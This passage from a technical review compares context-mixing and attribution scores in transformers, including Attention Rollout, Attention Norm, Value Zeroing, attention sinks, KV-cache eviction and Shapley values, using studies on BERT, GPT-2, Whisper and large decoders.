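BERT's access to the text after the target is a more specific problem. In the example, the words "work is in theater" after the blank show that a possessive is needed, so BERT can use the rest of the context to settle the gender. GPT-2 has to predict both the kind of word that comes next and the person's gender, and recent words help with the kind of word. A late "he" or "his" may contribute partly because it shows how the text has been referring to the person.

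The target representations also differ. In BERT, the target is the vector at the mask token, which stands for the missing pronoun. In GPT-2, it is the vector at the last word before the pronoun, such as "of", and this vector starts out representing that word.

The causal mask could explain why GPT-2 relies more on late cues. In GPT-2, the vector at the first cue can't include information from later tokens, while the vector at the last cue can combine information from all the text before it. In BERT, the vector at every cue can include information from all the others, so the first cue has no such disadvantage. But this doesn't explain why BERT relies on the first cue more than the others.

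The researchers had limited computing power, so they used the small base versions of both models. They also tested only gender agreement, and they suggest question answering as another task in which several parts of a text can point to the same answer. Larger decoders might well use repeated information differently.

### French homophones in speech recognition

The French homophone study allows a different comparison because some of its models have both an encoder and a decoder. In one recording, "On y trouve un aéroport" ("There is an airport there"), only the pronoun "On" shows that the verb is the singular "trouve" rather than the plural "trouvent", which sounds the same.

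Mohebbi and colleagues took their 1,000 recordings from the test set of Common Voice, a public collection of speech. In 720 of them, an article or similar word determines the form of a noun. In 257, a pronoun determines the form of a verb, and in the other 23, a noun and its article determine the verb's form.

They tested five recognizers. XLSR-53 and XLSR-1 are encoders with 24 layers that produce the transcription directly from the audio representations. The other three are versions of Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model, with 6, 12 and 24 layers. Whisper's decoder can use the words it has already written as well as the encoder's representation of the audio, so the cue word is available to it as both text and speech.

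The study compared raw attention, Attention Norm and Value Zeroing, but not Attention Rollout. For each score, Mohebbi and colleagues measured the cue word's share of the total contribution to the ambiguous word. All five models normalize before attention, so the study applied Attention Norm to a decoder of this kind a year before the gender-cue study. The two studies share two authors.

#### Where the models take in the cue

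In XLSR-1, as in XLSR-53, the cue contributed to the ambiguous word mainly in the middle layers. But in the encoder of the largest Whisper model, the scores for the cue were hardly higher than in a copy with random weights, apart from a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and in the last two layers.

In Whisper's decoder, the cue contributed a great deal, mostly through attention to the written cue. In layer 10, for example, "trouve" drew heavily on "On", and "aéroport" drew on "un". Mohebbi and colleagues suggest that the decoder handles most of the grammar because written words are easier to use than their spoken forms.

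Attention Norm and Value Zeroing largely agreed in both types of model, although Value Zeroing gave the cue a larger share in the trained decoder. This is the best evidence so far that the two scores would also agree in GPT-2. Raw attention was fairly uniform and was little use for finding where the cue mattered.

Raw attention fails differently here than in GPT-2, where it heavily favoured one cue. One possible reason is that Whisper's decoder input begins with special markers, such as one for the language. If these markers attract the attention that a first token often gets, the cue's share falls. In the biographies, the first token usually belongs to a cue, so the same tendency raises that cue's share.

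#### Checking the result in two other ways

Mohebbi and colleagues trained probes to predict from the ambiguous word's representation whether the word was singular or plural. In the XLSR encoders, accuracy rose sharply around layer 10, one of the layers where the cue contributed most. In Whisper's encoders, it rose gradually, with a jump at layer 20 in the largest model, where the cue's scores were higher. For Whisper's decoders, accuracy was close to 100%, but it was also very high with random weights. The probe could apparently tell singular from plural by recognizing the written words, so the test is uninformative for the decoders.

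They also removed the cue from the input and measured how much less confident the models became in the correct word.

| What they removed | XLSR encoders | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| The cue in the audio | Large drop | No significant drop |
| The cue in the decoder's written text | Not applicable | Large drop |
| Both | Not applicable | Large drop |

This test doesn't rely on any of the context-mixing scores, and it supports the results from Attention Norm and Value Zeroing. Whisper still needs the spoken cue in normal use, because the decoder has to transcribe the cue before it can use the written version to choose the form of the later word. Mohebbi and colleagues bypassed that step by silencing "On" in the audio but leaving the written "On" in the decoder's input.

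The tutorial notebook *Quantifying Context-Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, 2025) lets readers repeat part of the analysis with raw attention and Value Zeroing, but not with Attention Norm. In the last layer, its code applies the model's final normalization to the changed output before comparing it with the original. This step matters for any model that normalizes before each block.

The recordings contain only one cue for each ambiguous word, usually shortly before it. The study therefore can't show whether Whisper's decoder would favour the last of several cues, as GPT-2 does.

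## What happens to the scores in large decoder models?

In GPT-2, which has 12 layers in its base version, rollout put up to 98% of the weight on a single early cue. The large decoders in recent tests have 28 to 80 layers, and most of their heads put much of their attention on the first token. The extra depth mainly affects rollout, but the attention to the first token affects every score that uses attention weights.

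### Why rollout collapses onto the first token

Abnar and Zuidema expected rollout to favour the initial tokens in a decoder, and advised correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a decoder with only attention layers, one head per layer and no residual connections. In such a network, the product of the attention matrices gives the exact proportions in which each layer's output mixes the input tokens. They proved that as the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100% for every target, whatever the text.

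The first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Every later token gives some weight to earlier ones, because a softmax never produces an exact zero. Shares can therefore move towards the front of the text from layer to layer, but never back. The proof assumes that the query and key matrices and the accumulated product of the value matrices stay bounded, which keeps every attention weight above some minimum. After t layers, the share of input token j (for j > 1) is then at most

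C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

The effect appears even with two tokens and uniform attention. The first token's row of the attention matrix is (1, 0) and the second token's is (0.5, 0.5). The table shows the share of the second token's final representation that rollout would attribute to the second token itself, depending on how much weight each layer gives to attention rather than to the residual connection.

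| Weight on attention | Share kept per layer | After 12 layers | After 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention only) | 0.5 | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 (Attention Rollout) | 0.75 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 74% | 40% |

Rollout gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one-half, which delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. Rollout can collapse even if no layer favours the first token, as in the example, where the second token always divides its attention equally between itself and the first.

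Wu and colleagues extended the proof to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The shares still converge on the first token of the whole text, but more slowly. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the shares converge on the prefix.

Many decoders are also built to favour nearby tokens. One method, ALiBi, subtracts m(i − j) from the score that position i gives to position j, so attention falls exponentially with distance. Wu and colleagues calculated that the token with the largest total share after t layers then lies about t/(e^m − 1) positions back. With m = 0.5, that is 18 positions after 12 layers and 55 after 36, because the short steps back in each layer add up.

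They also trained small attention-only networks to find the right item among eight labelled ones. The right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, yet adding layers consistently shifted the networks' preference towards earlier items. The bias therefore affects the behaviour of such networks, not only the score.

### Measuring the residual connection

Large pretrained decoders behave differently. When researchers measure how strongly the prediction depends on each position, the first token doesn't account for everything, and the most recent tokens usually matter a good deal. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by the strength of the residual connection, which they measured in each layer instead of assuming one-half. The matrix for a layer becomes

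R = (1 − λ)I + λA

with the attention weight λ given by

λ = (‖X_out‖ + ‖Attn‖ − ‖X_in‖) / (2‖X_out‖)

Here X_in contains the vectors of all tokens before the attention block, Attn is what attention adds to them, and X_out is the sum of the two. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The formula averages the length of the attention output alone and the increase in length from adding it to the residual. This average is attention's Shapley value in a two-player game with the residual connection. Dividing it by the length of the sum gives attention's share, λ. In the three-token example from the first section, the attention output has a length of 0.77 and raises the total length from 2 to 2.49. The average of 0.77 and 0.49 is 0.63, so λ is 0.63/2.49, or about 0.25.

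Herasimchyk and colleagues then proved that rollout in an infinitely deep decoder collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ over all the layers is infinite. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some share in its own representation. In the two-token example, a constant λ of 0.05 leaves the second token 40% after 36 layers but practically nothing after 1,000. If λ starts at 0.5 and halves in every layer, the sum is 1 and the second token keeps 58% however many layers follow. The proof needs boundedness assumptions similar to Wu and colleagues'. Real models have a limited number of layers, so their sum is always finite, and in practice the total amount of mixing matters more than depth.

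According to the theory, the causal mask shifts weight towards the beginning of the text, while strong residual connections and a built-in preference for nearby tokens keep it near the end. At ordinary depths, these effects balance and often produce a U-shaped profile, with high influence at both ends and low influence in the middle.

### The test on 30 combinations of models and texts

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters on three text collections, including 1,000 passages of 256 tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their reference profile was the size of the gradient of the predicted next token's probability with respect to each input vector, averaged by position. They compared it with the rollout profile for the last token using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the weight must move to turn one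 profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Model (results on FineWeb-Edu) | Layers | Attention only | Fixed one-half | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT 7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM 176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Average of all 30 combinations | | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

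An average distance of 0.60 means the weight is off by about 153 positions in a 256-token text, compared with 23 positions for 0.09. In the two deepest models in the table, giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one-half is no better than leaving it out, as expected if rollout has already collapsed in both cases.

The result doesn't depend on gradients. When Herasimchyk and colleagues set one input vector at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for its predicted token, the average distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two reference profiles differed by 0.06, so little of the remaining error is clearly due to the rollout. The result does depend on how λ is measured. A simpler formula, the length of the attention output divided by the sum of both lengths, gave an average distance of 0.24 on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.10 for the Shapley formula.

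With Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens, the measured λ was again best for every model, but sometimes by only a small margin. For BLOOM 7B, the distance was 0.14 with the measured λ and 0.15 with λ fixed at one-half. For Qwen2.5 32B, the distances were 0.06 and 0.74.

A more demanding test used rollout to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change when the output of every attention block in six of the models was multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. For BLOOM 7B with the factor 0.8, rollout predicted that the last 26 positions would gain 8.4 percentage points of influence, but they gained 2.3.

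These results are averages for each position, not scores for the tokens of a particular text. For the ALiBi models, such as Falcon, MPT and BLOOM, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the queries and keys from the calculation, so that attention depended only on the distance between tokens. Their rollout therefore gives the same scores for any two texts of 256 tokens, and can't show whether a model relied on one word or its neighbour. For the other models, they calculated scores like those in ALTI, which account for the value vectors, and averaged them over the whole collection.

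Neither version uses raw attention weights. Removing the queries and keys also removes any extra attention they give the first token, and the ALTI-style scores tend to reduce the effect of tokens with short value vectors. The test therefore shows that the fixed one-half is badly wrong for large decoders, but not that raw attention weights would work well in rollout if the residual connection were given its measured strength.

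### Rollout on a single text

Standard rollout does poorly on individual texts in current decoders. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) plots it for two texts in Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. Nearly all the weight fell on a few unimportant tokens, such as the marker that opens every Llama input, and the pattern was much the same for both texts.

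They looked for the cause by multiplying out the product of the layers' matrices:

(A_N + I) ··· (A_2 + I)(A_1 + I) = I + Σ_i A_i + Σ_{i<j} A_j A_i + ··· + A_N ··· A_1

The terms correspond to paths with different numbers of attention steps, from none to N. A path that skips attention in a layer follows the residual connection there. In a 28-layer model, rollout's one-half rule gives a weighted average of 14 attention steps per path. Paths with a single step have about one ten-millionth of the total weight, so anything distinctive about them barely affects the sum.

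Liang and colleagues therefore normalized the one-step, two-step and three-step terms separately. The first token received less weight in these maps, especially in the one-step map, and the maps for different texts looked clearly different. To measure this difference, they trained an image classifier on maps from other models to recognize which text a map came from, then tested it on maps from Qwen2 1.5B. The classifier identified the correct text for 28% of the rollout maps, 53% of the one-step maps and 77% of the three-step maps.

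The test gives higher scores to maps that look alike in different models, but models may process the same text differently, so it can't show which map is most faithful. ALTI and the extended version of Attention Norm, which Liang and colleagues adapted to decoders, reached only 23% and 19%. The comparison does show that little of the difference between texts remains visible in rollout.

### How the first token becomes an attention sink

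The attention sinks that appear at BERT's separators are even more common at the start of a decoder's input. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 87% in Mistral 7B give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention.

Both models normally begin every text with a special marker. When Peng and colleagues left it out, the figure for Llama fell only to 89%, and only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, whatever word came first received as much attention as the marker had. In Mistral, the figure fell to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to sliding-window attention, which kept later tokens from attending to the marker in training, so the model never learned to treat the first position itself as a sink.

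In Llama, the causal mask is enough to make the first position recognizable. The first token attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens average several vectors that partly cancel. Peng and colleagues model the value vectors as having length 1 and the same cosine c with a common direction. The expected squared length of the output is then

c² + (1 − c²) Σ_j α_ij²

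With c = 0.5, this gives a length of 1 for the first token and about 0.57 for a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers turn this small difference into a very long vector that points in almost the same direction for every text. Heads in later layers attend to that direction when they add little to a token's representation.

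As in BERT, the value vector at a sink is usually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in a range of decoders, its median length is between 5% and 30% of the length of a typical value vector in the same head. But some sinks have long value vectors. According to *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), these sinks can dominate the output at many positions and seem to be the most useful for detecting false statements by a model. Researchers therefore need to measure a sink's value vector before dismissing the attention it receives.

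### What the scores make of a sink

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.01 on each of 20 others. The first token's transformed value vector has length 0.1, and the others have length 1. The first token's share of the total is 80% by raw attention but 29% by Attention Norm, because its score is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the other 20 scores add up to 0.2. If its vector were between 5% and 30% of the typical length, which is the measured range, its share would be between 17% and 55%.

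Including the value vector therefore corrects much of the distortion, but the first token still ranks first. Its score is eight times that of any other token because the little remaining attention is split among the others. In a long text, an attention sink can rank first by Attention Norm even though it adds less than the other tokens combined.

Value Zeroing could exaggerate the difference again, because cosine distance grows roughly with the square of the removed vector's length. If the rest of the layer treated all the vectors in this example alike, the first token's score would be 64 times that of each other token, or 76% of the total. The absolute distance would still be small, so it is worth looking at the distances before normalizing them. This exaggeration doesn't always happen in practice. In GPT-2, Value Zeroing ranked the first cue lowest, although raw attention favoured it.

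Rollout compounds the raw attention weights across layers. If each layer's averaged matrix gives 0.8 of the attention to the first token, then under the one-half rule each layer moves at least 40% of every later token's remaining share to the first token. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together have at most 0.2%.

#### A short vector can still matter

A sink's value vector also has an unusual direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it has a cosine of about −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. The sink therefore cancels a little of what the other tokens add. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse.

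They argue that sinks actively suppress the output of a head, which would be shortest at some attention weight below 1. Their formula for the length of the output is approximately

√(α²‖v_1‖² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²)

where α is the weight on the sink, v_1 is its value vector, κ is the average length of the other vectors, and γ measures how far they point the same way as v_1. With a sink vector of length 0.3, other vectors of length 1 and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest at a weight of 0.88. But its length there is 0.27, compared with 0.30 at a weight of 1. With numbers like these, most of the suppression comes from the short vector and only a little from its direction.

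*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) offers a compatible explanation for models that handle text, sound and images. Since most tokens attend strongly to the sink, it adds nearly the same vector to all of them, like a bias. Turning the heads' outputs slightly towards that vector improved the models' performance.

This makes a low score harder to interpret. Attention Norm and Value Zeroing compare tokens for one target in one layer, where a small vector should get a small score. But when the same small vector is added at every position and in dozens of layers, it can affect the whole model considerably. We still learn little from it about the particular text, because it hardly varies.

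### Removing tokens in decoders

In January 2026, Huang and Chan published the most direct comparison of raw attention and Value Zeroing in large decoders. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B on two sets of film reviews, a set of yes-or-no questions and two text-generation tasks. They used the last layer's attention weights as the raw attention scores. They didn't test Attention Rollout or Attention Norm.

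Their test corrects a flaw in earlier tests, which kept each input vector with a probability equal to the token's score and replaced it with zeros otherwise. Methods with higher average scores therefore kept more of the text. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, attention 17 and Value Zeroing 8, so comparing the outputs largely meant comparing how much text remained.

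To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, squaring the scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04, which lowers their average from 0.47 to 0.28 but keeps their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

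The keeping test is most likely to keep high-scoring tokens, and it measures how much of the original output distribution remains. The removal test is most likely to remove those tokens, and it measures how much the distribution changes, relative to an input consisting only of zeros. Higher results are better in both tests. Grad-ELLM in the table is Huang and Chan's method, which combines attention with gradients.

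| Score | Keeping: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B | Removal: Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.378 |
| Input times gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |
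| Random | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |

Value Zeroing and last-layer attention perform almost equally well in the two smaller models, and attention performs better in the largest one. Both clearly beat random scores at choosing tokens to keep. In the removal test, Value Zeroing is hardly distinguishable from random scores in any of the three models.

However, the yes-or-no questions dominate the removal averages for Llama 8B. Results on that task range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while those on the other four are all below 0.85. Without that task, attention and Value Zeroing both average 0.57, compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.50 for random scores. Excluding it nearly reverses the order of the methods, so the table gives little support for any general ranking.

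Attention and Value Zeroing did better on an older kind of test, in which Huang and Chan removed the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the predicted class changed. In Llama 8B, Value Zeroing had the best average, 0.286, followed by Grad-ELLM without its softened attention weights at 0.284 and attention at 0.276. In Mistral, attention came first with 0.302 and Value Zeroing second with 0.283. Random scores reached 0.231 in Llama and 0.238 in Mistral.

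These results differ from BERT's on sentences with one cue word, where Value Zeroing was far better than raw attention. As in the encoder studies, film reviews and biographies spread the evidence over many words, and a test based on the model's output doesn't directly evaluate a score for representations. Most methods did better than random scores only when more than half of the tokens remained, which suggests that the models need much of the surrounding text, regardless of how its tokens are scored.

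Attention did worse when Huang and Chan reused the original attention weights instead of letting the model recompute them after each removal, and several methods consistently outperformed it. Part of attention's success in the main test may therefore come from how removing a heavily attended token changes the other tokens' weights.

#### Attention with and without the value vectors

Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal test fills part of the gap left by Huang and Chan, because it includes attention multiplied by value length, which is Attention Norm for a single head. This score improved on raw attention, and adding direction helped further. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, with school mathematics problems and educational web pages of up to 512 tokens.

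The test never removed sinks, because removing them disproportionately hurt the attention-based rankings. If it had removed them, a method could have gained just by ranking the first token lower. The result therefore shows that value lengths helped even among ordinary tokens.

In a separate analysis of Llama, Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated how much of the variation in their contribution weights each ingredient explains.

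| Ingredients | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8% | 45% |
| Attention weight and length | 16% | 58% |
| Attention weight and direction | 61% | 83% |
| Length and direction, without attention | 73% | 2% |

The attention weight is the most useful single factor for estimating an ordinary token's contribution, but it is nearly useless for the first token, whose contribution depends mainly on the length and direction of its value vector. The removal test provides evidence that direction matters to the model's predictions. The percentages aren't independent evidence of this, because they describe the contribution weights, which include all three factors by definition.

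Unlike Value Zeroing, *ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) leaves the value vectors alone and changes the attention scores. It multiplies a token's scores by 0.1 in every layer before the softmax, then measures how much worse the model predicts a chosen word. In "Ben likes to eat burgers and", suppressing "burgers" worsened the prediction of "fries" the most. The method includes the effects of redirected attention, which Value Zeroing excludes within a layer. But multiplying by 0.1 moves a score towards zero, so a token with a negative score would receive more attention instead of less.

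### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

Engineers also score tokens to limit the size of a decoder's cache. The cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that the decoder doesn't have to recompute them, and it grows with the length of the text. As *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains, eviction methods score the stored tokens and keep only the top K, so later tokens can't attend to the rest.

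H2O, a popular method, scores a token by the total attention it receives from all positions. *Compactor* (2025) describes this method and a variant, SnapKV, that counts only the attention from the most recent positions. Under a causal mask, the full sum favours early tokens much as rollout does, because more positions can attend to them. For example, if each of four tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the sums from first to last are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25.

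*DepthKV* (2026) describes two versions of H2O. One uses only accumulated attention, and the other multiplies it by the length of the value vector. The second is close to Attention Norm, but it uses the value vector before the output projection and, by default, measures length as the sum of the entries' absolute values. *AhaKV* (2025) also combines attention with value lengths, but first squares the lengths and averages them over neighbouring tokens, because they vary abruptly from one token to the next and using them directly would leave fragmented text in the cache.

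These methods use value lengths, but that doesn't show how much the lengths help. *Compactor*, for example, applies them to every method it compares, so the differences between those methods have other causes. Eviction also differs from explaining a representation, because a token that has contributed little so far may become important later.

*A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) therefore predicts the attention that a token will receive. Its score is

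s_i = 0.1 â_i + log ‖v_i‖

where â_i is an estimate of the logarithm of future attention, up to a constant. (The formula also adds a tiny number to the length to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) The score gives the same ranking as multiplying the value length by the predicted attention raised to the power 0.1. A token with 1,000 times the attention of another therefore gets only about twice the score if their value vectors are equally long. Sinks, with their short value vectors, would tend to rank low. The method avoids losing them by always keeping the first four tokens, whatever their scores.

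The reason for this exception becomes clear from *DropKV* (2026), which calculates what eviction does to a head's output. Let p be the attention weight of the token, v its value vector and a the original output. Without the token, the other weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p) so that they sum to 1 again, and the new output is (a − pv)/(1 − p). The length of the change is

p/(1 − p) × ‖a − v‖

If p is 0.9 and v is close to zero, the new output is ten times as long as the old one. The sink added almost nothing, but it kept the weights on the other tokens low. *DropKV* squares this quantity and adds it up over several recent queries. For a single query, squaring doesn't change the ranking.

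In the three-token example, this score reverses the order of the separator and the content word. The calculation here uses the transformed value vectors.

| Token | Attention weight | Attention Norm | Change after eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (separator) | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| B (content word) | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| C (target) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

*DropKV* ranks A first because the output would change so much if C could no longer attend to it. Raw attention also ranks A first, so it can identify the tokens a decoder must keep better than Attention Norm does, even when it is less accurate at measuring what those tokens contributed.

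## Does a high score mean that the model used the information?

A contribution score describes one step of a long calculation, but people often use it to find out whether an input word influenced the predicted word. A token can change a representation considerably without affecting the model's answer, and a decoder may need to keep a token in its cache even if the token contributes almost nothing. Small examples show when a token's score doesn't match its influence on the prediction, and which scores are affected.

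### Influence through the attention weights

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a token S, whose value vector is zero, and 0.2 to a word W, whose transformed value vector has length 1. Attention Norm gives S a score of 0.8 × 0 = 0. Value Zeroing also gives it 0, because replacing a zero vector with zeros changes nothing. But S strongly affects the output by keeping W's contribution small. If we delete S, W's weight rises from 0.2 to 1 and its contribution becomes five times as large.

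Attention Norm and Value Zeroing both treat the attention weights as fixed, so they miss any influence that a token has through its key. Raw attention ranks S first whether its value vector is short or long, so it can't distinguish influence through the key from influence through the value.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* describes methods that use this effect by moving attention from sinks to more relevant tokens. One of them, Visual Attention Redistribution, takes a fraction of the attention on sinks and distributes it among image tokens that aren't sinks.

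Influence can also pass through the target's query. Suppose the word "river" adds a vector to the target's representation in layer 3, and this changes the target's query in layer 4. A head in layer 4 then gives "bank" 0.9 of its attention instead of 0.5. The layer 4 scores for "bank" reflect the full 0.9. The layer 3 scores for "river" reflect the size or effect of the vector it added there, which may be small even if the change in attention is large. In their 2024 primer, Ferrando and colleagues call it Q-composition when one head's output feeds into a later head's queries, and K-composition when it feeds into the keys.

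*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a gradient method for holding attention weights constant, because doing so may discard crucial information. The same criticism applies to Attention Norm and Value Zeroing when they are used to measure a token's total influence.

### Two tokens with the same information

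Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum but stops at 1:

y = min(1, i₁ + i₂)

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. The gradient is also zero whenever the inputs sum to more than 1, so neither removing one input nor taking a gradient shows that the network used them.

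In a transformer, two tokens could supply the same signal to a feed-forward block that saturates in this way. Value Zeroing scores would then miss both tokens' contributions to the block's output, although they would still include the change that the residual connection carries around the block. If the saturation happens in a later layer, both tokens can score high because removing either one changes the current layer's output, even though removing just one has no effect on the prediction. In either case, Attention Norm scores each token by the full length of its vector, because the method leaves out everything that happens after attention.

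Edin and colleagues describe another kind of redundancy, within attention itself, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If we block attention to the first token, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. Blocking only the second has no effect either, but blocking both lowers the output to 0. Value Zeroing keeps the weights fixed, so zeroing either of the first two values lowers the output to 0.5, and both tokens get credit. However, keeping the weights fixed also hides any influence a token has through the weights themselves.

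Gradients with respect to the attention scores, the numbers that enter the softmax, fail here too. Let a_j be token j's attention score, s_j its weight after the softmax, and g_j the rate at which the model's output z changes with that weight. Then

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_{k≠j} s_k (g_j − g_k)

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same effect g, every term in the sum is close to zero, because raising one token's score takes weight from others with the same effect.

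Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the most important 1% of attention weights and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects. They found cases in every input, with averages between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The exact numbers depend on these thresholds, but the redundancy is real, because in the cases they found, blocking the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the summed effects of blocking each alone.

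### Vectors that cancel

Suppose token P adds (5, 0) to the target, token Q adds (−5, 0), and everything else adds up to (0, 1). Attention Norm gives P and Q a score of 5 each, although together they add nothing. Value Zeroing also gives them equally high scores, because removing P changes the output from (0, 1) to (−5, 1) and removing Q changes it to (5, 1), both a cosine distance of 0.80. Removing both leaves the output at (0, 1).

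The individual scores are accurate, because removing only P would change the output a lot. But they are misleading if we read them as showing that the new representation contains a lot of both P and Q. ALTI, which measures how close each vector is to the output, gives both tokens zero in this example.

GPT-2 shows a similar conflict when given a text that introduces Yvette and Angie and ends with "Yvette decided to give a banana to". The right next word is "Angie". Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, examined heads that earlier research had named Name Movers and Negative Name Movers. Both kinds draw on the first "Angie", but the Name Movers, in layers 10 and 11, raise the score for "Angie" as the next word, while the Negative Name Movers, in layers 11 and 12, lower it. Adding the heads' vectors before measuring the length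 of the sum accounts for cancellation within a layer, but not between layers. The first "Angie" could therefore have a high contribution score in both layer 10 and layer 12 even if its effects on the prediction in those layers partly cancel.

### Testing groups of tokens

One remedy is to remove several tokens together. Another is to average each token's effect over different orders of adding the tokens, as Shapley values do. The saturating network shows how much the choice of test matters. All the numbers are for one of its two inputs, with both inputs set to 1 and a reference value of 0.

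| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove this input alone | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 |
| Remove both, then restore this one | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is 0.5 because this input adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Restoring one input after removing both takes less computation than averaging over all orders, and it shows that either input is enough on its own. But it misses inputs that work only in combination. If the output were min(i₁, i₂), restoring one input would leave the output at 0, while removing only one would lower it from 1 to 0.

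Methods that divide the output among the inputs can also miss a joint effect. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes min(i₁, i₂) from a subtraction and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The basic rule of their method, DeepLIFT, gives all the credit to the smaller input. With inputs of 3 and 2, the first would get 0 and the second 2, even though the output would fall to 0 if the first input were 0. Shapley values would give each input 1. Shrikumar and colleagues developed a second rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, to get closer to the Shapley values.

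Shapley values based on the length of the head's output also give a sensible answer for S and W. The length is 0.2 with both tokens, 1 with W alone, and 0 with S alone or with neither, so the Shapley values are −0.4 for S and 0.6 for W. The negative value correctly shows that S shortens the output.

Even if we average over orders, we still have to decide what counts as a contribution. If we use the first entry of the vector, the Shapley values of P and Q are 5 and −5. If we use the length of what the two tokens add, both values are 0, because each token adds 5 to the length when it comes first and removes 5 when it comes second.

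The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. A text of 20 tokens has 190 pairs but more than a million possible groups, and an exact Shapley calculation generally needs a result for every group. Sampling requires fewer evaluations, but 100 random orders of 512 tokens would still take about 51,200. Removing large groups also creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues cites a proof that, in realistic settings, integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can be unreliable for predicting how a model would respond to a changed input.

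Edin and colleagues approximate the joint effect with a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. They make the softmax flatter during this pass, so that more tokens with different effects have substantial weight and the gradient no longer vanishes. This estimated the joint effect better than ordinary gradients did, but removing the correction usually hurt their complete method less than removing either of the other two. They concede that the joint effect is the right quantity only if the change being considered would affect several of the interacting scores together.

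Attention weights can't show whether the model used the information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) proposes a method that learns to use a model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing parts of a text. The paper acknowledges that the weights reflect only the effects of separate removals, not interactions between tokens.

### What the token added, and whether it mattered

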